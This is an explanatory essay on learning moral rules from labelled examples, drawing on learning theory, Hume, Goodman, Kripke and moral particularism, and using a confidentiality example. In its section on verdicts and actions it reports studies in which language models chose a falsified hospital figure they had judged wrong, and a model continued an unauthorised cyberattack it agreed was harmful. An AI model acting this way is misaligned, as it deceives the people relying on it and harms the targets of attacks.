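# Learning Moral Rules from Examples: Sample Complexity and the Problem of Induction

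## What it means to learn a moral rule from labelled cases

Learning a moral rule from labelled cases means using a teacher's verdicts on some situations, such as "permissible" or "wrong", to work out how to judge new ones. The learner may be a child, a trainee doctor or a computer program. Computer scientists treat this as supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which the training material includes the answers. Philosophers treat it as induction, inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, which raises the old problem that the observed cases do not settle the rest by themselves. So a teacher needs to know how many cases are enough (the sample complexity of the rule) and what besides the cases could justify relying on the result.

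Courts have worked in a similar way for centuries. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges, who look for the pattern in past decisions and extend it to the dispute in front of them. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, a judge chooses among them by appeal to justice, policy or principle. The comparison is good but incomplete, because judges also publish reasons that guide later courts, while a labelled case in the strict sense contains only a verdict.

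### Why teach by cases at all

People can often agree about a case without being able to state the rule behind their verdict. In the extreme form, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding, someone is sure that an act is wrong but cannot give a reason that holds up. Three studies in *Just wrong?* found it in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a mixed sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The paper takes this as evidence against the view that people reach moral verdicts by applying principles. Some theorists think that the participants do apply a principle, such as one about harm, without noticing. The dispute matters less for a teacher, because a principle that people apply but cannot state is still hard to write down.

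The alternative to learning a moral rule from cases is to write it down. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a rule that forbids doctors to share medical records with anyone but the patient without consent. Anyone can read such a rule and check whether a system follows it, but whoever writes it must list every condition that changes the verdict and decide in advance which value takes priority when two conflict. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) adds that a rule precise enough to settle every case would no longer simplify, which is what people want rules to do.

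Real guidance on confidentiality supports this. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, describes confidentiality in *Disclosing patients' personal information* as a duty that "is not absolute". A doctor may disclose with the patient's consent, when the law requires or permits it, for the overall benefit of a patient who lacks the capacity to decide, or in the public interest. The public-interest ground has no complete list of conditions. Under a companion text, *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*, the doctor must consider the harm to the patient, the harm to trust in the profession, the danger to other people, and whether a less intrusive step would do, but the guidance does not specify how to weigh these. Some exceptions also have exceptions. A doctor should usually respect a competent adult's refusal to allow disclosure even when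 that adult risks death, may override it when other people are in serious danger, and in very exceptional circumstances may override it even when nobody else is.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, say that learning from examples can pick up preferences people never make explicit and can generalise to some situations nobody foresaw. They also note that it needs a lot of data, lacks guarantees, and is exposed to the risk that someone tampers with the training material. They favour combining written principles with learning. How well such combinations work is an empirical question, but learning from cases alone is the easiest to analyse.

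### An example small enough to count

May someone disclose what another person told them in confidence? Suppose twenty yes/no questions describe every case in which this comes up. The twenty below all have a basis in General Medical Council guidance, though most apply equally to a priest, a lawyer or a friend.

| What the question concerns | Features, each answered yes or no |
| --- | --- |
| The person's wishes | 1. explicit consent given; 2. consent reasonably implied; 3. objection on record; 4. capacity to decide; 5. practicable to ask; 6. asking would endanger someone; 7. asking would defeat the purpose |
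| The law | 8. disclosure legally required; 9. disclosure legally permitted |
| What is at stake | 10. silence exposes a third party to serious harm; 11. silence exposes the person who confided to serious harm; 12. danger imminent; 13. serious crime involved; 14. disclosure would distress or harm the person; 15. disclosure would damage wider trust |
| The manner of disclosure | 16. anonymous information would do; 17. a less intrusive remedy exists; 18. only relevant details passed on; 19. recipient able to act; 20. recipient will keep it confidential |

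Twenty questions with two answers each give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible cases. A few would be odd in real life, but counting them all gives a convenient size for the whole space.

This tidy setup hides some moral judgments, because somebody has to decide whether a danger is "serious" before the learner sees a yes or a no. The General Medical Council notes that "serious crime" has no agreed definition. A language model usually reads a story in ordinary prose, in which nobody has marked the features.

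### The vocabulary, using the example

A *feature* is one property of a case that the learner can use, here one of the twenty answers. A *labelled case* is a full set of answers together with a verdict. In the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) write the training data as a finite sequence S = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)), where each x is a described case and each y is its label. In their example, the cases are papayas, described by colour and softness and labelled by taste. The learner returns a function h that assigns a label to every possible x, including those not in S.

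The *target rule* is the rule the teacher wants learned. Suppose it permits disclosure if the person explicitly consented, if the law requires disclosure, or if silence exposes a third party to serious harm and no less intrusive remedy exists. Otherwise, disclosure is wrong. The rule is much cruder than the official guidance, and the teacher need not be able to state it. It makes disclosure permissible in 851,968 of the possible cases and wrong in the other 196,608.

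Now suppose the teacher takes 100 labelled cases from a general practice where threats to third parties rarely come up, and the learner settles on a shorter rule: permissible with explicit consent or a legal requirement, otherwise wrong. The *training error* is the share of the 100 cases in which this rule contradicts the label. It will be zero if the sample contains no case that the short rule gets wrong, meaning one with no consent, no legal requirement, a third party in danger and no gentler remedy.

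The *error on new cases* is the share of new cases from the same source that the rule misjudges. If the rule misjudges one in a hundred of the cases that arise at the practice, the error is 1%. If all 1,048,576 combinations were equally common, the same rule would have an error of one in sixteen, or 6.25%. An error rate therefore means little unless we know where the cases come from.

Before training, the teacher fixes two tolerances. The *error rate* ε is the share of new cases that the learner may misjudge. With ε = 0.05, the short rule is accurate enough for the practice but not for the even mix. The *failure probability* δ is the tolerated chance that training ends with a worse rule than ε allows. The teacher needs this second tolerance because training cases are drawn at random, and a draw can be unlucky. The probability that 100 random cases include no troublesome case is (15/16)¹⁰⁰,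 about 0.0016, for the even mix and 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, for the practice. The short rule's mistake is therefore easier to miss in the practice, but it also causes fewer errors there. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how many cases a learner needs, bases its formula on this relationship.

Every mistake counts equally toward ε, however serious it is, but the 1% of cases that the short rule gets wrong are ones in which keeping quiet may lead to someone's death. A teacher who cares about those cases would have to ask for a much smaller ε, give serious errors extra weight, or deliberately seek out such cases.

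The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner can choose from. One simple class contains every rule of the form "permissible exactly when these features have these values". Each of the twenty features must be yes, must be no, or does not matter, so the class contains 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 rules. A larger class, which includes the target rule, also allows several such lists of conditions joined by "or".

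*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same cases equally well. In the unlucky sample from the practice, the short rule and the target rule both fit all 100 labels. A learner that prefers short rules picks the wrong one because of that preference, not because of the cases. Confining the learner to one hypothesis class is also a bias, since it excludes rules before the learner sees any cases. Removing all bias would not solve the problem, because the no free lunch theorem shows that no learning method does well on every possible task.

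### Noise-free and noisy learning

Learning is *noise-free*, or "realizable", when some rule in the hypothesis class labels every case correctly. Stefanus (2018), in *Foundations for Machine Learning*, gives the textbook definition of PAC learnability under this assumption. A class is PAC learnable if enough random cases let the learner meet the chosen ε and δ, whatever the source of the cases and whichever rule in the class determines their labels.

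The assumption can fail because the class of rules is too limited. A learner with only the single-list rules cannot express three alternatives joined by "or". If every combination of features is equally common, its best rule is the empty list, which permits every disclosure and is wrong on three cases in sixteen. The learner needs a richer class, because more cases will not reduce this error.

It can also fail because of the labels. Two teachers may judge the same description differently, or a teacher may respond to something the twenty features leave out, such as the age of the person who confided. Tennant and colleagues point out that moral assessments vary with the person giving them, the time and the context, and that clearly labelled data are often impossible to get. "Noise" in moral labels therefore includes both slips of attention and sincere disagreement, and it is not obvious that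 a learner should treat the two alike.

*Noisy* learning, which theorists call "agnostic", drops the assumption. *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) explains how to move from the noise-free theory to this one. The learner now aims to come close to the best rule in the class, and ε measures how far it falls short of that rule. This doesn't guarantee a good rule, because the best one in the class may still be bad, such as one that permits everything.

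### Three kinds of cost

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) distinguishes three measures that people often conflate when they discuss how hard a moral problem is. *Run-time complexity* is the number of steps a system takes to solve a problem. *Training-time complexity* is the number of steps needed to train the system. *Sample complexity* is the number of data points it needs, which depends on where the cases come from and on ε and δ.

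In the confidentiality example, the three differ greatly in size. Applying the target rule to a new case takes at most four look-ups. A naive learner that tried all 3,486,784,401 single-list rules against 100 cases would make up to about 349 billion comparisons. Getting the 100 labels might take the longest, if each one takes an hour of an ethics committee's time. Stenseke grants that the three can be hard to separate in practice. Training time is the run time of the learning procedure, and if each case takes one unit of time to arrive, sample complexity and training time coincide.

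The distinction is useful when someone praises moral intuition for its speed. An experienced nurse may see at once that she has to break a confidence. On Stenseke's account, such an intuition seems to take little effort only because we don't count the process that produced it, whether that was years of practice or a long training run. Speed is also no evidence that the intuition is sound. Checking that requires comparing it with the alternatives, which is slow too.

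### Verdicts and actions

A learner may also output an action, such as sending the warning or keeping quiet, and the action need not match the verdict. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave several open language models 248 scenarios in two separate calls. In one call the model judged which option a third person should choose, and in the other it made the choice in that person's position. In one scenario Dana, a hospital administrator, can save jobs by recording an average emergency-room wait of 29 minutes when the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged the honest entry to be right but made the false one in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it chose the option it had judged to be wrong about one time in five.

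Part of the gap may arise because the model reasoned before giving its verdict but had to act by replying with a single letter. Reasoning about the stakes before acting narrowed the gap. Training also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a gap and Tulu 3 showed none that the test could detect, although both start from the same pretrained model. Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier work by Shao and colleagues on privacy, the norm closest to keeping a confidence, in which models answered questions about privacy better than they respected it when acting.

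The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply once models operate as autonomous agents. A much more capable model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, has also shown this gap. According to The Indian Express' report *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of an unauthorised cyberattack it was carrying out, then either asked whether continuing would be harmful or simply let it continue. The model agreed that attacking the target would be harmful but went ahead anyway.

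## Why a finite set of cases leaves the rule open

The 100 labelled cases from the general practice fitted both the target rule and a shorter rule that ignored danger to third parties. They also fitted many other rules, and we can count them.

### Counting the rules that fit

Here, a rule is a list that gives one verdict for each of the 1,048,576 possible cases. Each case can receive either of two verdicts, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with 315,653 digits. Each new labelled case eliminates exactly half of the remaining rules, those that give that case the other verdict. After m distinct cases, 2^(1,048,576 − m) rules remain. A hundred such cases reduce the number of possible rules by a factor of about 10³⁰, but the number remaining still has 315,623 digits.

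However many rules still fit the teacher's labels, exactly half of them permit disclosure in any given unlabelled case, and half forbid it. This is because each rule that permits disclosure in that case can be matched with one that forbids it there and agrees about every other case. Both rules fit the labels equally well, since no label covers the case where they differ. The split is the same after 100 labels as after 1,048,575, when only two rules remain and they disagree about the last case. A learner with no inductive bias has only the labels to go on, so it has no reason to prefer either answer.

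Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two options for each, so there are eight possible bowls. Someone tastes six of them. There are four ways the last two could taste. Whatever a learner predicts, it is right about both bowls in one of the four, right about only one bowl in two of them, and wrong about both in the remaining one.

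The argument applies only to unseen cases. If a dozen situations make up nearly all of the practice's work, a learner can do well there by memorising a dozen verdicts, without generalising. The argument is also about the number of rules. If half the rules permit an act, it is 50% likely to be permissible only if all the rules are equally likely, which is a large assumption.

### Hume and the missing premise

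Hume posed the philosophical problem in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*. He asked what entitles us to go from "the bread I have eaten so far nourished me" to "this bread will nourish me". A strict proof is impossible, because there is no contradiction in something that looks just like bread behaving differently. An argument from experience would be circular, because all such arguments already assume that the future will be like the past.

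The counting argument covers only the first of these points. The second means that any success earlier systems had with new cases, after training on similar ones, cannot justify trusting this system, because going from those systems to this one is another inductive inference. Hume did not expect anyone to stop making such inferences. In his next chapter, available online from Renascence Editions, he argues that if no argument leads the mind to take this step, some other principle of equal weight must do so, and he identifies that principle as custom. Custom is an inductive bias that explains why people generalise as they do but does not show that they are right to.

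Hume's argument applies to a learner that has only labelled cases, because the learner is predicting a teacher's verdicts, and what a teacher would say is a matter of fact. This holds even if moral truths, unlike facts about bread, can be established by pure reasoning, as in geometry. Hume's argument would not apply to moral truths established that way, but the labelled cases would then be at most a check on the reasoning.

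### Goodman's riddle, with a moral counterpart

Hume's missing premise is that the future will be like the past. Nelson Goodman argued in 1954 that even if this premise were guaranteed, it would not tell us what to expect. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to opposite predictions about emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

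The same construction works for disclosing confidences. Call a disclosure "permong" if it happens before 2030 and is permissible, or happens in 2030 or later and is wrong. Every disclosure the teacher has approved so far is both permissible and permong. A learner that infers "permong" instead of "permissible" will agree with its teacher until the end of 2029 and will then start disclosing exactly what it should keep secret.

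The date is not one of the twenty features, but an ordinary feature can cause the same problem. Suppose asking the patient would not have endangered anyone in any of the practice's 100 cases (feature 6). The rule "follow the target rule unless asking would endanger someone, in which case do the opposite" then fits all 100 labels but misjudges 524,288 of the possible cases, which is half of them. The 100 cases could lack this feature simply because none involved a violent partner.

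Goodman adds to the counting argument that "carry on in the same way" does not yet specify how to continue. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, past data always contain several patterns, and these continue in incompatible ways.

### What did the teacher mean?

In both Hume's and Goodman's problems, the teacher has a target rule, but the learner can't be sure of finding it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rule-following, and Saul Kripke's 1982 book about them, cast doubt on whether the teacher has such a rule at all.

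Wittgenstein starts with pupils who have to continue a series of numbers. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) uses the series 2, 4, 8. Most people would continue with 16. Someone who thinks the rule is to add 2 and 4 alternately would write 10, and a cubic formula yields 2, 4, 8 and then 7004.

Kripke applies the problem to a person who already knows the rule. Verheggen sets out his example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and you now calculate that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic asks how you know that by "plus" you did not mean "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Your past answers fit both operations. Remembering what you had in mind doesn't help much either, because, as Kripke notes in a passage reproduced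 in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, he had given himself "only a finite number of examples".

For a moral teacher the question is less bizarre than it sounds. Suppose she has used "serious harm" for assaults, infections and overdoses, and now a patient's secret is about to cost a third party their life savings. Did she always mean harm of any kind, or only harm to the body? Her record doesn't settle it, and she may find that her memory doesn't either. If so, there was no target rule covering this case until she decided it. (Moral particularists doubt that sound verdicts rest on general rules in the first place, which is a separate worry.)

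An obvious repair, defining the target rule as whatever the teacher would say if asked, faces three objections that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists against this kind of answer. First, people's dispositions are finite, and at an hour per case our teacher would need about 120 years without sleep to get through the example. Second, people make systematic mistakes. Third, what someone would say is different from what they ought to say. The third is the serious one here, because a teacher usually wants the system to learn her sound verdicts, not the ones she gives when tired or prejudiced.

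Kripke called the rule-following problem a new form of scepticism while comparing it closely with the work of Hume and Goodman, and *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds that combination strange. Hume's and Kripke's problems do seem to differ, since Hume's concerns the gap between past and future events, while Kripke's concerns the gap between what a person meant and what they do now.

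### The no free lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned the counting argument into theorems about learning methods. According to the basic no free lunch theorem, every learning method gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average, when all possible target rules are weighted equally.

Stenseke illustrates this with three days of weather, each sunny (S) or rainy (R), which gives eight possible histories. The mistakes of two forecasters are shown below. Both predict sun on the first day. After that, one predicts the same weather as the day before and the other predicts the opposite.

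| Actual weather | Mistakes, "same as yesterday" | Mistakes, "opposite of yesterday" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSS | 0 | 2 |
| SSR | 1 | 1 |
| SRS | 2 | 0 |
| SRR | 1 | 1 |
| RSS | 2 | 2 |
| RSR | 3 | 1 |
| RRS | 2 | 2 |
| RRR | 1 | 3 |

Each forecaster has one perfect history, three with one mistake, three with two and one with three. That makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. The same is true of all 128 possible forecasting methods. For any given method, we can work out the weather from its sequence of hits and misses, so each of the eight histories gives a different one of the eight possible sequences.

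Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation is the standard practice of holding back some labelled cases and keeping whichever candidate does best on them. On his view, nobody can formally justify this over keeping the candidate that does worst.

This argument depends on giving each target rule the same weight. In the confidentiality example, that amounts to deciding each of the 1,048,576 verdicts by coin toss, which real teachers don't do. If verdicts were decided this way, consent in one case would have no bearing on the next, and there would be nothing to learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore treat equal weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible. Wolpert thought that anyone who prefers a different weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify his own, and they seem to be right, since equal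 weights are as much a claim about the world as unequal ones.

A weaker result, which needs no weighting, is that for every method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. In the version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, if a learner has labels for at most half of the possible cases (half is 524,288 here), then some target rule and some mix of cases will give it an expected error of at least a quarter, although another method would make no mistakes. So there is no universal learner, and a method that does well on confidences does so because its bias happens to suit them.

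### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the sceptical conclusion rests on a wrong picture of what learning methods are. The method "choose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training cases", for example, needs two inputs, the data and a model, which here means the set of rules it chooses from (a hypothesis class). It should be judged by whether it does about as well as that class allows. Learning theory can show that it does, given enough cases and a class that isn't too flexible, but there is no such guarantee for a method that chooses the rule with the most mistakes. This difference rebuts the claim that all methods are equally good.

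Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha defended a local view of induction. Even if every induction needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, as Hume supposed when he based all induction on the uniformity of nature. Someone who teaches a system about confidentiality can instead defend something like "these twenty features cover what matters" or "a few short lists of conditions capture the verdicts", which are claims an ethics committee can debate.

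The committee's reasons will depend on further inductions, which have their own assumptions, and so on without end. Okasha finds this regress less troubling than Hume's circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that local assumptions are closer to how people justify their inferences, but don't think that settles the matter.

The guarantee also depends on the hypothesis class, since the best rule in a poor class may be the one that permits every disclosure. Nobody writes out the hypothesis class for a large neural network, so the assumption that needs defending is hard even to state. The network's bias comes from its design, its pretraining and the details of its training procedure, and models trained identically on the cases can end up with different values.

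### Simplicity and the language of rules

Another reply is that a sensible learner prefers simple rules, and "permong" is less simple than "permissible" because its definition needs a date.

Goodman anticipated this objection. Let "wrissible" be the reverse of "permong", so that a disclosure is wrissible if it happens before 2030 and is wrong, or happens later and is permissible. For someone who grew up with these two words, "permissible" is the word whose definition mentions a date, because it means "permong before 2030 and wrissible afterwards".

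The problem arises even with ordinary words. Suppose two clinics keep records of patients who refuse disclosure. Clinic A records whether the patient has the capacity to decide and whether a third party is in danger. Clinic B records capacity and whether the answers to Clinic A's two questions match. Each form can be worked out from the other, so both carry the same information. All the labelled cases so far concern patients with capacity, and the teacher permitted disclosure when there was danger and forbade it when there wasn't. The shortest rule that fits these cases is "permissible if there is danger" on A's form and "permissible if the answers match" on B's. The two rules give opposite verdicts for every patient without capacity.

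Nobody would design clinic B's form, which is a good reason to prefer A's, but that reason rests on a judgment about which distinctions matter morally and doesn't come from the labels. Theorists have a partial answer for general-purpose languages. A rule's length in one such language can exceed its length in another by at most a fixed amount, the length of a manual for translating between them. That amount stops mattering with unlimited data, but with 100 cases it can determine which rule the learner chooses.

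Even in a sensible vocabulary, a preference for short rules can mislead, as it did at the general practice.

### The appeal to shared practice

Wittgenstein looked for the answer in what people do together. Ghojogh and Ghojogh read him as saying that a rule has force only within a practice in which people learn it, apply it and correct each other. Kripke's solution is similar. No private fact about a speaker makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57, but a community can accept those who give it and correct those who say 5. Colleagues would likewise correct a junior doctor who thought that the duty of confidentiality lapsed in 2030.

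Wright (1984) accepts that the community can provide a "thinner" kind of correctness this way. But he holds that if the aim was an objective meaning that settles new cases in advance, the community "ultimately fares no better" than the lone speaker. The community, too, has judged only finitely many cases. Ethics adds a difficulty that arithmetic lacks, because a whole profession can agree and be wrong, and professions can disagree. A priest and a doctor may extend the rule about confidences to new cases differently, each with their colleagues' full support.

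For a machine, corrections from the community are mostly more labelled cases, so the counting argument applies to them too. Unlike a fixed training set, they keep coming, so if the system mishandles a new kind of case, somebody may notice and correct it. This doesn't ensure that the system gets a new kind of case right the first time, and a later correction does little to repair a mistake such as revealing a secret.

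### Writing the rule down

Badea and Artus (2021) argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that a teacher who puts the rule into words faces the same difficulty, because any rule in words has an unlimited number of readings, including some that fit the wording but that its author would not approve of. They take this from Wittgenstein's point that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application.

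One of Badea and Artus's examples is from Plato. "Pay your debts" sounds clear until a friend in a rage demands his knife back so that he can kill someone. Another is from American football, where players once linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade this "flying wedge". The sport banned it because it was dangerous, made the game dull and left little room for skill, although the rules had never mentioned skill. A further rule, such as "interpret the other rules in the spirit of the game", would itself need interpreting. Badea and Artus conclude that the values that guide interpretation lie outside the rules and cannot become rules. The first claim is convincing, but the second is stronger than the football example supports, since the new rule did deal with the wedge.

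Words also narrow the set of possible rules far more quickly than cases do. One labelled case settles one of the 1,048,576 verdicts. The sentence "disclosure is permissible whenever the person has explicitly consented" settles 524,288 of them, provided that the reader understands "explicitly consented" as the writer did. Usually the reader will, but it is unclear whether a patient has explicitly consented if he nodded while half asleep, or if he signed the form before he knew the diagnosis. To decide, the reader has to extend the phrase from a finite number of clear instances to an unclear one.

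The danger of a misreading depends on what the system can do. Badea and Artus propose a "Law of Interpretative Exposure", under which the risk grows in proportion to a machine's causal connection to the world. A program that drafts advice about disclosure for a doctor to read is less dangerous than one that sends the letters itself. One of their remedies, "Show, not Tell", again requires the teacher to choose examples.

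## Is there a pattern for the cases to reveal?

Real teachers don't choose verdicts at random, so their cases may have a pattern that a learner could find. But some philosophers deny that morality follows general principles, and some also deny that right actions share anything that can be described without moral words. If they are right, a teacher who collects labelled cases may be looking for a rule that does not exist, or one that the learner cannot see.

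For a learner, a list of verdicts has a pattern if a description much shorter than the list produces it. The target rule in the confidentiality example takes one sentence and settles all 1,048,576 verdicts. Such rules are rare because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible rules. Writing out a full list takes 1,048,576 bits (yes/no digits), and fewer than one possible rule in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than that. So a teacher who expects a pattern is assuming something substantial about morality.

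### Reasons that change sides

*Moral particularism* is a family of views that give general principles no fundamental role in morality. Its opponents are called generalists. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by the generalists Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, opens with an example. We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge that this was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide that it was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict.

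Confidentiality works the same way. Suppose a doctor reveals a secret without consent, which seems wrong. If we learn that silence would have put a third party in serious danger, the disclosure may have been permissible. If we then learn that a less intrusive remedy was available, it was wrong after all. The target rule gives all three verdicts. A rule can therefore exist even when the verdict flips with each new fact, but it has to mention several facts.

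Generalists can explain the promise example by giving each feature a weight. Breaking the promise counts against the action in every version of the example. Saving a life outweighs the broken promise, but the further deaths make the reasons against the action stronger again. Philosophers call a principle "contributory" if it specifies only whether one feature counts for or against an action, and "absolute" if it determines whether the action is right or wrong.

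Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects even contributory principles as a foundation for moral thought. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that what a feature contributes can change direction. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Your original reason has changed direction rather than been outweighed. Similarly, if an act is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. Dancy calls this the *holism of reasons*. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, adds the example of pleasure, which often makes an action better but doesn't when a sadist takes it in a victim's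 pain.

A patient's objection normally counts against disclosing her secret. If her violent partner told her to object, the objection may instead be a reason to tell someone.

There could still be a rule here, because a rule can include the reversal. For example, an objection could count against disclosure unless someone forced the patient to make it, in which case it would count in favour. For an extreme case, suppose disclosure were permissible exactly when an odd number of the twenty answers were yes. Changing any one answer would reverse the verdict, and whether a "yes" counted for or against disclosure would depend on all nineteen other answers. This rule can be stated in one line, even though it makes reasons about as holistic as they can be.

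According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Dancy responds that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". That would be a problem for a theorist who wants principles to explain why actions are right. It would matter less to a teacher, because even an accidental pattern can be used to predict verdicts while it lasts, though there is less reason to expect it to last. Dancy's later, fairly cautious position is that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles, which Väyrynen notes is compatible with morality having some patterns.

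Holism rules out learners that give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results. Other learners can represent features that interact, but they need more cases and more computation.

### Shapelessness

Holism may only make the rule complicated. The *shapelessness thesis* is more threatening, because it implies that right actions, or cruel ones, share no similarity that can be picked out in non-moral terms. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* traces the idea to a 1981 paper by John McDowell.

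McDowell accepts that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral, which means that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Any action exactly like a right action, in exactly similar circumstances, is therefore also right, so a list of right actions described in non-moral terms must exist. But the items on the list may have nothing in common that can be expressed without moral concepts, in which case an outsider could not learn from even a long list how to continue it.

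Supervenience also helps a learner less than it seems to, because it concerns all the facts about an action and its circumstances, and the learner may see only twenty answers.

Väyrynen quotes several philosophers who find shapelessness plausible. Margaret Little's example is cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but inflicting pain during a spinal tap is not. Little thinks only the concept of cruelty lets us say what the cruel acts share. Debbie Roberts doubts that an outsider could learn which acts fall under a moral concept without engaging with the evaluations that insiders use it to make. A program that receives only descriptions and verdicts is in much the same position as this outsider, so if Roberts is right, learning moral rules from labelled cases has a serious problem.

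How serious this problem is depends on which version of the shapelessness thesis is true. On the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" does not include any non-moral description of what cruel acts have in common. This need not worry a teacher, because a learner can use a shared feature whether or not it is part of a word's meaning. On the strong version, cruel acts have no non-moral feature in common. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature. McDowell himself claimed only that supervenience does not rule out shapelessness.

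### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that people's ability to learn moral words shows that there must be a pattern. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument formally. In plainer terms it goes like this:

1. The moral supervenes on the non-moral, so there is a true statement of the form "an action is right if it is like this, or like that, or …", which may go on forever.
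2. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
3. They can then apply it correctly to actions they have never come across.
4. They could not do this unless right actions shared a pattern, describable in non-moral terms, that people pick up from the examples.
5. So there is such a pattern, and a statement of it is a moral principle.

The pattern doesn't have to be a single shared feature. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have no one thing in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would accept "has feature A, or B, or C" as a pattern. The target rule for confidences has this form, since it permits disclosure on any of three grounds.

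Even if the argument works, it covers only the cases that people can judge competently. Step 3 is plausible for cold-blooded murder but much less so for a doctor who must weigh a patient's trust against a vague threat to a stranger, because competent people disagree about such cases and nobody can independently check who applied the word correctly. The argument could therefore establish a pattern in the easy cases without settling whether there is one in the hard cases.

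Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, attacks step 4. Following Jay Garfield, he argues that a pattern people can learn should be short and clear, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". This objection seems weak, because people follow rules of grammar that they cannot state.

Tsu's next alternative is the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes, which Dancy also used in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) to answer the charge. On this theory, people learn what typical birds are like and count penguins as birds because penguins have enough of the typical features. This shows that competence doesn't require a feature that every case shares. But suppose an action is right when it has at least three of five typical features. Two right actions may then share only one feature, and no feature belongs to all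 right actions, yet "at least three of these five" is a short rule that a learner could find.

Much the same is true of defaults, such as "birds fly", which people stop applying to a bird when they learn it is a penguin. Tsu argues that a pattern with exceptions is not a pattern, but that follows only if the exceptions themselves have no pattern.

Tsu's last alternative, from McDowell, is harder to accommodate. Perhaps people classify actions alike because they share a "form of life", meaning a background of interests, feelings and senses of what resembles what. Tsu's example is an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes before his aged parents. Someone from China may recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner who has watched the dance several times may have no idea why the term applies. The foreigner could still learn to label this dance correctly, but would have trouble with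 the next act of filial piety, which might look nothing like a dance.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that moral words apply to things because of how those things are, so it would be incredible if people consistently applied one word to things with no common pattern. Tsu replies that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and compositions. He regards "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as a pattern. But it isn't trivial for a learner, because it determines the label of any number of new stones.

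Väyrynen's examples give another reason to doubt step 4, although he aims them at believers in shapelessness. People apply "painful", "red" and "horse" to new cases, yet these words are notoriously difficult to define in other terms. If moral words are similar, competence with them doesn't require a pattern that someone could state without them. But then shapelessness isn't special to morality and gives particularism little support. In his 2011 survey, Väyrynen also questions the move to principles in step 5. That move requires some substantive moral principles to be true in virtue of moral concepts alone, which many philosophers doubt.

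### What the learner might be facing

The debate can run together three situations that differ greatly for a learner with only descriptive features.

There may be no pattern at all. If so, labelled cases give a learner no information about new ones, and no inductive bias helps except by luck. People would have the same problem, so their reliable agreement about many new cases is evidence of a pattern, at least in those areas.

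The pattern may instead be too long for anyone to state, perhaps a rule with ten thousand exceptions. Väyrynen stresses that this would not make morality shapeless, because shapelessness is supposed to hold in principle, not just because of human limits. Given enough cases, a large neural network could learn such a rule, but nobody could check the rule by reading it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that practical wisdom requires a finite number of relevant considerations and a finite number of things that can cancel them. Critics reply that wisdom may be a more modest skill, which can fail in entirely new circumstances. A trained system might well fail in such circumstances too.

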